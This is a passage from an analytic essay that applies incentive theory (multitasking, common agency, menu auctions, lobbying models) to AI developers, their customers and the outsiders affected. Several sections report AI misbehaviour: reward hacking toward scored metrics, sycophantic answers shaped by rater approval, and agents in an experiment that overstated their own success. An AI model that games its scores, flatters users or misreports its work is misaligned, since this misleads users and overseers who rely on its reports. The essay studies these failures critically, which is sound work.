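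Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that a fixed wage can be best even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Their example is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. Without a bonus, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor will focus entirely on the schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward timely completion although commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buildings are more standardised and their buyers can check quality.

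They cite Anderson and Schmittlein's study of why some electronics firms employ their own sales staff and others use independent agents on commission. The best predictor was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Firms with poor measures tended to employ salespeople directly, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid strong commissions. The finding fits the theory, but firms that cannot measure sales well probably differ in other ways that could also explain it.

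Weakening the bonus is difficult when the principals act separately. Suppose a bank stops rewarding speed so that its developer will put more effort into unusual loan files. The developer builds one AI model for all its customers, and it still earns as much from the other customers that reward speed. The bank gives up some of its influence over speed and gets only a small part of the improvement it hoped for.

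A principal can also look for an agent who already cares about the unmeasured task. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show that when a company pursues both profit and social impact, and impact is harder to measure, investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares about impact more than they do. Delfgaauw and Souverijn found that a supervisor who prefers certain tasks distorts effort, as a poor performance measure does, and that the two distortions can partly or fully offset each other. By the same reasoning, customers might benefit from a developer that cares more about safety than they do, but they would have to identify it by something other than measured safety.

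The argument also applies to the AI model as an agent in training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes that the model divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality and that the training score covers only some of them. Let w be a dimension's true importance, r its weight in the score, and λ how far the score, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the model's behaviour. The paper defines a distortion index equal to λr/w + (1 − λ) for a dimension the score covers and 1 − λ for one it omits. If λ is 0.8 and r equals w for every covered dimension, the index is 1 for covered dimensions and 0.2 for omitted ones, so the model shifts effort away from the omitted dimensions.

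Wang and Huang use the index to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one, so a score built from their ratings overweights satisfaction and underweights accuracy. Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before release, because developers can inspect a reward model directly, while employers can't do the same with a human supervisor's judgement. The calculation requires a value for w, but a developer with many principals has no single value to use, since a bank and a student would choose different ones.

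With a fixed budget, only the relative weights in the score matter, so a dimension rewarded at 1.2 times its true importance can get too little effort if another is rewarded at five times its own. Their claim that a dimension gets too much effort whenever its weight exceeds its true importance therefore needs correcting.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI models use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. They prove that the share of dimensions covered by evaluation falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. But the proof counts all dimensions equally, and a single test of the finished task could reveal faults in many pairs at once.

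*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which two AI agents built statistical models on their own, and each specialised in the metric that determined its score. They reported their own performance fairly accurately on a prediction task but were often too optimistic when the task was to build a simulator. In the most extreme case, an agent's internal check passed although the evaluators' software rejected almost all of the simulator's output. That agent was already at its maximum effort setting, so a customer could not have avoided the failure by paying for more computation.

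### Attributes that only outsiders value

If only outsiders value an attribute, measuring it better does not help, because the principals would not reward it anyway. The loss in that attribute then depends on how strongly the principals reward everything else. An extension of Dixit's linear model gives a rough estimate of the loss, but this calculation is new and not from the published literature.

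Suppose a developer produces three attributes. Principals can measure accuracy and speed, each worth 1 per unit to them in total. Nobody measures or pays for the third, care with the records of people who are not customers. Effort on each attribute counts from the level the developer would choose without any bonus, so a negative number means less care than that. The attributes are substitutes. The marginal cost of each rises by 1 with effort on it and by 0.5 with effort on either of the others. If the total bonus rate is s on both accuracy and speed, the developer chooses efforts x₁, x₂ and x₃ that satisfy

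x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ = s

0.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ = s

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ = 0

The solution is x₁ = x₂ = s and x₃ = −s. Accuracy and speed each rise by s, and care falls by the same amount.

The joint gain to the principals and the developer is 2s, minus s² for effort and αvs² for risk. With αv = 1, principals who act together choose s = 1/2. The undoing argument from Dixit's model gives s = 1/(1 + n) for n separate principals. The last column of the table also subtracts the loss to outsiders, assuming they value care at 1 per unit.

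| Who sets the rewards | Change in accuracy and in speed | Change in care | Gain to principals and developer | Gain after outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals acting as one | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Two acting separately | +0.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Ten acting separately | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Two acting separately, each wanting one attribute and unable to penalise the other | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
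| Any number, with a risk-neutral developer | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Principals who don't coordinate crowd out the neglected attribute less than principals who do. Their weaker incentives reduce their own gain but also protect outsiders, and in this example two principals do more good overall when they act separately than when they cooperate. A policy that helped customers coordinate would hurt outsiders unless it also gave someone a reason to pay for care.

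The protection disappears when the developer is risk-neutral, because the bonus rate is then 1 for any number of principals. It also disappears when each principal wants a different attribute and cannot penalise the other attribute. A united principal would take into account that a bonus for accuracy draws effort from speed. A bank that wants only accuracy ignores the ministry's loss of speed, and the ministry ignores the bank's loss of accuracy, so together they set stronger incentives than a united principal would. *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco, 2010) finds a similar effect in a different model, where two regulators each oversee one of a firm's projects. They compete for the firm's attention and give it stronger incentives to cut costs than a single regulator would. The firm also invests more in its abilities beforehand, because it expects to keep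 more of the benefit.

The last two rows seem closer to an AI developer's situation than the second and third, at least for attributes that a single customer wants, because its customers can seldom penalise it for each other's results and its investors may not mind much risk. Outsiders keep some protection where free-riding among customers weakens the incentive.

All of this assumes that the attributes are substitutes. Rewarding accuracy would leave care unchanged if the two did not interact, and would increase care if effort on accuracy made care easier. Work that stops an AI model from misreading loan files, for example, probably helps applicants as well as the bank. But engineers' time and the time before a release are limited, which makes most attributes substitutes to some degree.

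### When the reward leaves something out

The linear model predicts a limited loss, because the developer stops shifting effort once the cost exceeds the bonus. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about an agent that doesn't stop there. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute makes the person better off but uses up part of a fixed limit on what is feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as the limit allows.

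They first prove that if this process settles down, it leaves every omitted attribute at its floor. Otherwise the system could take a little more from an omitted attribute and use it to raise one that counts. The person might still be better off, if the gains outweigh the losses. Their main theorem adds a condition called compactness, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall for ever without either breaking the feasibility limit or pushing the person's wellbeing below any given level. If the condition holds, the system will eventually push the person below any chosen level of wellbeing, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without the condition, this guarantee fails.

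Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are hard to measure. Total value rises at first and later falls, and this happens whichever two attributes they include.

The combined rewards of a developer's principals can serve as the incomplete objective. Each principal may know exactly what it wants, but the sum of their rewards depends only on attributes that at least one of them pays for. The theorem then predicts that a developer that pursued revenue without limit would push every other attribute to its minimum. Real developers face costs that stop them earlier. As their methods improve, they can also build more, so for a while they can raise the rewarded attributes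 without giving anything up, but they still have no reason to protect the omitted ones.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It rules out any measure of value with a worst possible outcome, but an incomplete objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. It also doesn't guarantee harm, because the lowest possible levels of the attributes may be high. In one of Neth's examples, total value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the system maximises happiness alone. It ends with happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, so total value rises if both started at 2 but falls if both started at 3.

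Neth proposes a simpler condition instead. If some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible world in which it sits at the floor is worse than today's, then pursuing the incomplete objective to the end must leave people worse off than they started. This seems a better test for AI models because one can apply it to a single attribute. For example, the warning applies if no gain in speed and accuracy would make up for a model that took no care with personal records. Neth's result concerns only the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm would come.

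Neth also suggests treating the attributes as parties who bargain over a fixed stock of resources, with the omitted ones as parties whom nobody represents. This is nearly literal for a developer with many customers, since an attribute goes unrewarded when the people who care about it take no part in the bargaining.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid the harm by changing the objective as circumstances change, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most. Neth objects that this requires measuring the attributes that were left out because nobody could measure them. This is also harder with several principals, because each controls only its own part of the reward and nobody is responsible for the total.

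### When more principals cover more attributes

Having more principals may also leave fewer attributes unrewarded. If a hospital tests an AI model for privacy, a newspaper tests it for false quotations and a bank tests it for arithmetic, the developer has some reason to care about all three. The reward for each may be weak, but a single customer would probably have tested for only one and left the other two unrewarded.

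Costa, Ferreira and Moreira (2005), in *Biased managers, organizational design, and incentive provision*, studied this trade-off between the strength and balance of incentives by comparing an ordinary hierarchy, where an employee has one boss, with a matrix structure, where the employee has two. One boss is better unless managers' biases towards particular tasks are large. Carrasco explains that two bosses compete, which offsets their individual biases.

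In Dixit's model, two bosses with opposite biases can be better for a company than one biased boss. Suppose the company values two independent tasks at 1 per unit each, with k = 1 and αv = 1. An unbiased boss would set a bonus rate of 1/2 on both, for a net gain of 0.5. A boss who values one task at 1 + b and the other at 1 − b sets unequal rates, and the gain falls to 0.5 − b²/2. If the employee instead has two bosses with opposite biases, each of whom counts half of the company's gain, the biases cancel. The only loss then comes from the weaker incentives of common agency, so the gain is 0.44 whatever the value of b. Two bosses are better once b exceeds 1/3.

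This works only if the biases point in opposite directions. A bank that overvalues accuracy and a ministry that overvalues speed can correct each other, but neither corrects the other's indifference to loan applicants. Adding customers of the same kind weakens incentives without making them more balanced. Adding a different kind of principal, such as a regulator who answers to the applicants, can do more for a neglected attribute than adding more banks.

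### Candidates in AI models and whether anyone pays

Customers may pay for longer answers than they want. Wang and Huang describe evaluation scores that rise with length even though users would prefer brevity, which trains models to be wordy. A developer that charges per token also has a reason to tolerate wordiness, since longer answers earn it more. Competition limits the effect because customers can compare their bills, but only if they also know how long the answers needed to be.

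In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, higher reasoning effort made the agents' runs longer, costlier and more complex without a matching gain in quality. The two agents reached similar quality on the main metric, though one's estimated cost was about seven times the other's. These results come from one set of tasks and may not hold elsewhere, but they show that spending can be a poor guide to quality even when evaluators can measure quality well.

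Customers want an AI agent to report honestly on its own work, but they often can't check whether it does. When they rely on the agent's report, they reward reported success, which gives the developer more reason to produce confident reports than accurate ones. Customers can measure and reward honesty if they run an outside check, as the experimenters did. Such checks cost money, and they seem most necessary for open-ended work like building a simulator, where the agents' reports were least reliable.

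A system's effects on people who are not customers are the most likely to go unpaid. These include errors in loan applicants' records, help that a model gives to someone who wants to harm a third party, and the effects of recommended content on a community. A customer may pay to avoid these effects when they threaten its reputation or expose it to a lawsuit, so the developer has some incentive to prevent harms that outsiders can trace to a particular firm. Customers have no such reason to pay to prevent harm that is spread thinly over many people or that nobody can trace.

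We can't tell from public spending data how large these gaps are. Ramp and Menlo Ventures count what businesses pay each developer, but a payment to Anthropic or OpenAI buys accuracy, speed, privacy and caution together. To find out what customers pay for privacy, for example, we would need to see the same model sold with and without it, or see how spending changes when only privacy changes. A developer's spending on safety doesn't prove that customers pay for it either. Like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, an agent may willingly do some unrewarded work, and may do less of it as the rewards for other work grow.

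## Bargains that suit the paying parties and harm outsiders

Outsiders lose when a developer puts its effort elsewhere, and they can also lose when a principal pays the developer for something that harms them. This can happen even if every principal sees exactly what the developer does. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out the theory of such deals. In its model, the principals pay for the agent's action itself, whereas in *Common Agency*, published the same year, they pay for an uncertain outcome.

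### How a menu auction works

In a *menu auction*, each principal simultaneously names a payment for every action the agent could take, knowing what the actions are worth to the other principals. The agent then picks the action that leaves it best off, counting both the payments and its own costs, and collects the payments offered for it. No principal can charge the agent, so the lowest possible offer is zero. Bernheim and Whinston's examples include builders who quote separate prices for parts of a government project, and regular diners who tie their tips to good service.

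Suppose a developer can add one new feature to its next model and is choosing between two that would cost it the same. Feature A would let a marketing firm assemble profiles of private individuals from scattered records. Feature B would improve translation for a publisher.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the marketing firm | 10 | 0 |
| Worth to the publisher | 0 | 7 |
| Worth to the people profiled | −8 | 0 |
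| Total for the two principals | 10 | 7 |
| Total for everyone | 2 | 7 |

The publisher will offer up to 7 for B. The marketing firm only has to match that, so it pays 7 for A and keeps 3. (The developer is then indifferent, but a slightly higher payment would make it choose A.) The publisher pays nothing and gets nothing, and the people profiled lose 8. Society gains 2 from A, when it could have gained 7 from B.

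A would be the wrong choice for society even if the harm were much smaller. The principals together gain only 3 more from A than from B, so any harm above 3 outweighs the advantage.

If the people profiled could pool their money and bid, they would pay up to 8 to stop A, and the developer would make the right choice, B. But they and the publisher would together have to pay the developer 10 to outbid the marketing firm. By Bernheim and Whinston's formulas, the people would pay between 3 and 8 of that to be left alone.

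### Why truthful offers maximise the principals' and agent's gain

In a *truthful equilibrium*, the difference between a principal's positive offers for any two actions equals the difference in what those actions are worth to it. Each principal decides how much it wants to gain, subtracts that amount from the value of every action and offers the remainder, or zero if the remainder is negative. The marketing firm wants to gain 3, so it offers 7 for A. The publisher can't expect to gain anything, so it offers its full 7 for B.

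If all the offers are positive, the total payment for an action equals its total worth to the principals minus the gains they keep, which are the same for every action. An agent that maximises payments minus its own costs therefore also maximises the combined gain of the principals and itself. Bernheim and Whinston proved that this holds even when some offers are zero, and that a truthful equilibrium always exists. The harm to the people profiled does not affect the agent's choice, because they make no offer.

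A principal's influence also depends on how cheaply it can reward the agent. Suppose the publisher can pay in licensed text, which is worth 1.5 to the developer for every 1 it costs the publisher. Its offer can then be worth up to 10.5 to the developer, and B wins. Bernheim and Whinston showed that in such cases the agent maximises a weighted sum of the principals' gains, giving more weight to principals that can reward it cheaply.

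### How the principals can miss a better deal

Menu auctions also have equilibria that are bad for the principals themselves. Suppose a developer can build a fast model (A), a cautious model (B) or a compromise between them (C). A bank values A at 10, B at 0 and C at 7. A ministry values A at 0, B at 10 and C at 7. The compromise has the highest total value, 14, but the developer's choice depends on what the bank and the ministry offer to pay.

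| | Offer for A | Offer for B | Offer for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, bidding only on its favourite | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministry, bidding only on its favourite | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bank, truthful | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Ministry, truthful | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If each bids only on its favourite, the developer builds A or B and takes the whole value of 10. Neither principal can get the compromise, C, built alone, because the bank, for example, would have to offer 10 for C to match the ministry's bid for B, and C is worth only 7 to the bank. This is a coordination failure, since each principal ignores C only because the other does.

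With truthful offers, the developer earns 6 whichever action it takes, and it builds the compromise. The bank and the ministry each keep 4, which is the best joint value, 14, minus the 10 that the other principal could have obtained with the developer alone. Bernheim and Whinston proved that each principal's gain follows this rule whenever there are two principals and the agent doesn't care which action it takes.

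Under this rule, an agent profits from disagreement between its principals. If the fast model became worth 12 to the bank, the bank would still keep 4, but the ministry would keep only 2 and the developer would get 8.

The principals may also fail to pay for something they both want, as when each of Gailmard's two committees waits for the other to order an audit. In an example from Prat and Rustichini's *Games Played through Agents* (2001), an action is worth 2 to each of two principals and costs the agent 3. In one equilibrium neither principal offers anything, but in another each pays 1.5 and the agent acts. The agent acts in every truthful equilibrium of this example.

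Failing to reach a compromise is not always bad for society. If the compromise between the bank and the ministry imposed costs of 5 on outsiders, and the fast and cautious models imposed none, the compromise would be worth 9 overall, less than either of those models.

### Whether principals make truthful offers

Bernheim and Whinston give two main reasons to expect truthful offers. One is that a principal loses nothing by making them, because whatever the others offer, at least one of its best replies is truthful. A principal can start from any best reply, keep its payment for the action the agent chooses, and change its other payments to make the whole offer truthful. If the agent sticks with that action, the principal's gain is the same. If the agent switches, it must be to an action for which the principal now offers more, and a truthful offer leaves the principal with the same gain there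 too.

The other reason is that truthful equilibria are stable when principals can talk to each other. In the example with the compromise, the bank and the ministry could meet, see that they are both getting nothing, and agree on the truthful offers. Neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. Bernheim and Whinston proved that truthful equilibria always survive such talks, and that any equilibrium that survives gives the principals the same gains as a truthful one. But they consider only talks among principals. The bargain over the profiling feature is stable in this sense because the people it harms take no part in the talks.

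Laboratory evidence is much less favourable. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, described an alternative, the *natural equilibrium*, in which each principal offers money for at most one action, as in the bids of 10 on a favourite. In their experiment, the natural and truthful equilibria led to different actions. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's action in 65% of matches and the truthful equilibrium's action in less than 5%. The published version, *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001), gives the same figures.

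Kirchsteiger and Prat also showed that a natural equilibrium is much easier to compute. A principal who bids on one action chooses a single number, whereas a truthful bidder must value every action, including those it expects never to happen. The experiment used only one game, and professional negotiators with large stakes might do better. Even so, a result under 5% makes it hard to treat truthful equilibrium as the normal outcome.

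Lefebvre and Martimort also raise a theoretical doubt in *Reform for Sale* (2023). They point out that if offers are truthful, the agent takes the same action however the principals group themselves, so the theory can't explain why some interests organise and others stay inactive. In their model, a policymaker's hidden effort makes a reform more likely. If the groups cannot collect money from the policymaker, they free-ride on one another, as in other models with limited liability. Groups with small stakes may then pay nothing, which would explain why they stay inactive.

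The agent's private information can also push the outcome away from a compromise. *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2015) studies principals who try to influence an agent in opposite directions without knowing its preferences. When the principals' views become more extreme but the jointly best action stays the same, the agent's average action doesn't change, but its actions become more spread out.

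Bernheim and Whinston's result covers only a single agent, whereas many businesses pay more than one AI developer. Prat and Rustichini showed that with several agents, the principals may have no efficient equilibrium. Suppose a hospital group gains 10 if two developers both adopt a common format for medical records, and a software vendor gains 6 if either refuses. Adoption has the higher total value. But the vendor needs to win over only one developer, so the group must offer each of them at least 6 to be sure of adoption. That comes to 12, more than the 10 the group would gain, so no stable set of offers secures adoption.

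### When the agent captures the gains

The examples so far assume *transferable utility*, meaning that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, however much they have. This is a poor assumption for taxes and transfers, where the question may be who needs the money more. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) dropped this assumption in *Common Agency and Coordination* and proved that truthful equilibria are still *Pareto efficient*, a weaker form of efficiency. This means that no other feasible action and payments could make one of the principals or the agent better off without making another of them worse off.

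Their proof assumes for contradiction that a better combination exists. The principals' truthful offers for the action in that combination would already pay the agent at least as much as the combination does. The agent turned those offers down, so it can't gain from the better combination, and some principal must. That principal could have obtained the action by raising its offer slightly, so its original offer was not a best reply, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

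An efficient deal can still be bad for the principals. Dixit and colleagues considered a government that can make direct transfers to organised groups in return for political contributions. If there are at least two groups, the government captures all the gains. Suppose one group withholds a contribution of 20. The government cuts that group's transfer by 20 and gives the money to another group, which then raises its truthful offer by 20. The government loses nothing, so no group has any bargaining power. Each group ends up worse off than if nobody had lobbied, but each would want to start if nobody were lobbying. A single group that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would keep all the gains.

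A developer that rations computing capacity could be in a similar position. Suppose it has 100 hours to divide between two customers, who each value every hour at 1. By Bernheim and Whinston's rule, the developer gets the full 100, because if one customer gives up an hour, the developer can sell it to the other for the same price. Now suppose each customer values its first 50 hours at 1 and further hours at only 0.5. If one customer left, the other would value the freed hours at only half as much, so each customer keeps 25 and the developer gets 50. Dixit and colleagues likewise note that lobbies keep part of the gain if the government can favour them only through wasteful measures, such as subsidies that distort production.

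Galiani, Long and colleagues (2016), in *Horizontal and Vertical Conflict*, tested a simple version of this theory in the laboratory. Two principals offered payments to an agent who chose a tax rate and the level of a public good. The principals' interests diverged more when they were more unequal. In theory, the agent should have earned an average of zero with equal principals, about 0.27 with moderate inequality and 1.33 with high inequality. The actual averages were 0.56, 0.59 and 0.78. The agent earned more when the principals disagreed more, but the total increase was only about a sixth of what the theory predicted, and the first step could easily have been due to chance. Among participants who had answered every question about the rules correctly, the total increase was twice as large, though still well short of the prediction. The principals also paid the agent a substantial amount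 when they were equal and had nothing to compete over.

### An agent that cares about outsiders

Dixit and colleagues warn that their basic theorem covers only the principals and the agent, so the result can still be inefficient for everyone else. But if the agent is a government that gives some weight to every citizen's welfare, its choice is Pareto efficient for all citizens, including those who don't lobby.

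The same reasoning applies to a developer with some concern for outsiders, who may still choose the feature that harms them. Suppose the developer with the two candidate features counts harm to outsiders at a quarter of its value. The harm of 8 from profiling then counts as 2, and A still beats B by 8 to 7. The choice is Pareto efficient, because switching to B would make the marketing firm worse off. The developer would choose B only if it gave the harm a weight of more than three eighths.

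A small weight on harm to outsiders does prevent harm that the developer can avoid with little loss to itself. If the developer could protect the people profiled by giving up 1, without making the feature less useful, a weight of a quarter would be enough for it to do so, because it would count the harm as 2. A developer that gave outsiders no weight would not protect them.

Some theories assume that contracts can specify the agent's action. Lefebvre and Martimort note that these theories don't explain why society doesn't simply require the action that is best for everyone, including people who are not organised. One likely explanation for AI is that the parties can see the action, but a court and the people harmed cannot. The marketing firm knows it bought a profiling feature, but a person in one of the profiles may never find out.

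### What would count as such a bargain in AI

A harm from AI is part of such a bargain only if a principal's reward or instructions changed what the developer or the model did, and the harm fell on someone outside the deal. An error that nobody wanted doesn't meet the first condition, even if it hurts outsiders. The menu auction fits best where a large customer negotiates a contract for particular features. Customers who pay a list price are probably closer to a natural equilibrium, because they buy the product they like best and seldom tell the developer what they would pay for a compromise.

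Such bargains could plausibly arise when AI agents act on websites for their users. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models the joint gain of a user, the provider of an AI agent and the platform on which the agent uses the user's account. From this gain it subtracts the full cost to the platform and third parties of leaked private data, fraud, security flaws and extra load on systems. If the provider invests i, this cost is ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), where ρ₀ is the risk without investment and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. In a real bargain, the three parties would count only the part of the cost they bear themselves.

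The difference can be large. Suppose ρ₀ = 8, ρ₁ = 1, each unit of investment costs 0.5, and investing has no other benefits. If the three parties bear all of the harm, they choose an investment of 3, which reduces the harm to 2. If they bear only a quarter of it, they invest only 1, and the harm is 4. All three may be content with the deal even though outsiders bear 3 of the 4 units of harm.

The law of agency gives third parties some protection. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that if principals could take the gains from their agents' dealings and refuse liability for the harms, people would stop trusting agents and eventually refuse to deal with them. This gives principals a reason to accept liability, but it best protects people who can refuse, such as a shop owner who can decline to trade with an AI agent. A person whose data the agent leaks may never have dealt with it, and so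 may have had no chance to refuse.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as an example of a firm's AI agents harming other firms. The case shows that an AI agent can harm a company outside its arrangement with the firm that runs it, but it is weak evidence of a bargain because it doesn't show that any customer wanted the attack or paid for it.

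*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* offers a different explanation for harms of this sort, in which the model is the agent. AI agents divert some of their capacity from useful work to raising a proxy score, and more total diversion raises the risk of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. An agent has some reason to hold back if its firm's revenue pays for its computing power. But a common loss would reduce that revenue more than it would reduce the score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and increases diversion. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. A firm that restrains its own agents bears the full cost, while the lower risk also benefits every other firm.

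## Organized and diffuse interests in shaping AI models

When an AI model harms many people, they may never make its developer an offer, even if their combined losses exceed what the paying customers gain. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, because everyone who shares in the result can free-ride on the others' efforts. Social scientists had often assumed that groups would further their common interests just as individuals further their own.

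### Why some groups organise

Suppose a change to a model would be worth 1,000 in total to those it helps, and persuading the developer to make it costs 100. If two firms share the benefit equally, each gains 500, so either would come out ahead even if it paid the whole cost. They would probably bargain over who pays, since each firm's decision affects the other. If 100,000 users share the same benefit, each gains 0.01, and no single user's contribution affects what the others do.

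When members of a group have unequal stakes, the one with the most at stake may pay for the shared benefit alone, like the dominant customer in the earlier example with ten customers. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". But students who free-ride on a bank's spending on model accuracy get the accuracy the bank wants, which may be on loan files rather than chemistry.

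Large groups can organise if they have what Olson called *selective incentives*, which reward or punish individuals according to whether they contribute. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and medical and legal associations offer journals, certification and referrals. People with little money or status seldom have such means. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace to picket. Olson observed that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers. Loan applicants seem even harder to organise, because many never learn that a model processed their file.

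### How much organised groups gain

Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale* (1992), which a journal published in 1994, takes the organised groups as given and works out their effect on policy. The agent is a government that sets tariffs. The principals are industry lobbies, which offer campaign contributions that depend on the policy. Everyone else takes part only by voting. As Grossman and Helpman (1995) restate the model in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, the government maximises

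G = ΣCᵢ + aW

Here Cᵢ is the contribution from lobby i, W is the welfare of the whole population, and *a* is what a dollar of general welfare is worth to the government compared with a dollar of contributions. The government cares about W because its chances of re-election depend on how well off voters are.

When the policy changes slightly, each lobby's contribution changes by exactly as much as its members' welfare, Wᵢ. If the contribution rose by less, the lobby and the government could both gain by moving the policy further. This is a weaker condition than truthful equilibrium, since it concerns only small changes around the chosen policy, but it does require offers that vary smoothly. We can therefore replace changes in contributions with changes in welfare. The government ends up choosing policy as if it were maximising

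ΣWᵢ + aW

Members of organised groups count in both their lobby's welfare and the population's, so their welfare has a weight of 1 + *a*, while everyone else's has a weight of *a*.

For example, suppose a tariff would give steelmakers 10 and cost consumers 15. If only the steelmakers are organised and *a* is 1, the government counts the gain as 20 and the loss as 15, and imposes the tariff. If *a* is 50, it counts the gain as 510 and the loss as 750, and rejects the tariff. If the consumers are organised too, both sides have the same weight, so the government rejects the tariff whatever *a* is. Grossman and Helpman note that when every industry is organised and every voter belongs to a lobby, the lobbies' attempts to take income from one another cancel out.

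### Why the estimated weight is so high

A government that sells protection should have a fairly low *a*. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also called *Protection for Sale*, estimated *a* from US non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties, across 107 manufacturing industries in 1983. They found a weight of about 0.98 on general welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so *a* is about 49. The 95% confidence interval for the welfare weight, 0.97 to 0.99, implies an *a* between about 32 and 99. Their working paper (1997) put *a* between 50 and 88.

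If taken literally, these numbers mean that the government valued a dollar to an organised group only about 2% more than a dollar to anyone else. The steelmakers' gain of 10 could then justify a loss to others of at most 10.2. The estimate reflects the low level of protection, since the barriers covered on average 13% of an industry's imports. Even so, Goldberg and Maggi could reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about general welfare.

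A small extra weight can still matter a great deal. It leads the government to reject policies that waste much more than they give to the lobby. But if the government can take a dollar from unorganised people and give it to a lobby without waste, it gains by doing so however large *a* is. Dixit and colleagues point out that a government with such a tool would push unorganised groups down to bare subsistence. They consider this unrealistic, which was one of their reasons for dropping the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A developer that moves scarce computing capacity from free users to a large customer may come close to making such a transfer.

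The low barriers have other possible explanations. Most people may have belonged to some lobby, so that the lobbies offset one another. Goldberg and Maggi estimated that lobbies represented between 84% and 88% of the population, but the margin of error was so wide that the true share could have been less than half. *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) proposes that exporters, who wanted access to foreign markets, held back the industries that wanted protection. In its estimates for 2002, the exporters' welfare counted for as much as that of the owners in all the industries competing with imports. Restraint that looks like concern for the public may therefore result from two organised interests opposing each other.

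Other economists doubt that the standard test can tell these explanations apart. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler economy in which organised industries got protection when imports surged. The test gave similar estimates, although no one in the simulation was buying policy. Ederington and Minier (2008) object that industries classed as unorganised also receive protection, whereas the theory predicts that the government would favour imports over them. The estimate is therefore good evidence that lobbies did not get all the protection they wanted, but much weaker evidence that the government cared 49 times as much about the public as about contributions.

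No one seems to have estimated *a* for any AI developer, and the American figure doesn't carry over because developers have no voters. Users can cancel their subscriptions, but outsiders have to rely on the law, the developer's reputation or the conscience of the people who run it. If *a* were 0.25 for some developer, the developer would weigh a paying group's gain five times as heavily as an equal loss to people who pay nothing. To estimate *a*, researchers would need to know what customers asked for, offered and got, and most of that information is in private contracts.

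### Who can change a deployed model

The large companies that provide most of the developers' revenue from business customers don't need to organise, because each has enough at stake to act alone. Each can negotiate for a feature or move its spending, and keep most of the benefit unless its competitors get the feature too.

Governments can act as buyers or as licensing authorities. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay to take the model out of service. This gives developers a reason to change their models, but neutrality is hard to measure, and vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system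 prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). A developer might therefore satisfy the buyer through disclosure without changing the model's behaviour much.

China sets conditions on access to its market. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content such as calls to subvert state power. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document that set measurable tests for the content rules. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also draw at least 300 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test prevents a developer from passing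 by having its model refuse almost everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of distortion when a principal rewards only one of two tasks.

If an American agency refuses to buy from a developer, the developer loses one customer, but a Chinese regulator can bar a developer from the entire public market in mainland China. As a result, Chinese chatbots commonly decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. These demands also show that an organised principal does not necessarily represent the people it governs. Chinese users who want frank answers about politics are a diffuse group, and the state's requirement conflicts with what they want.

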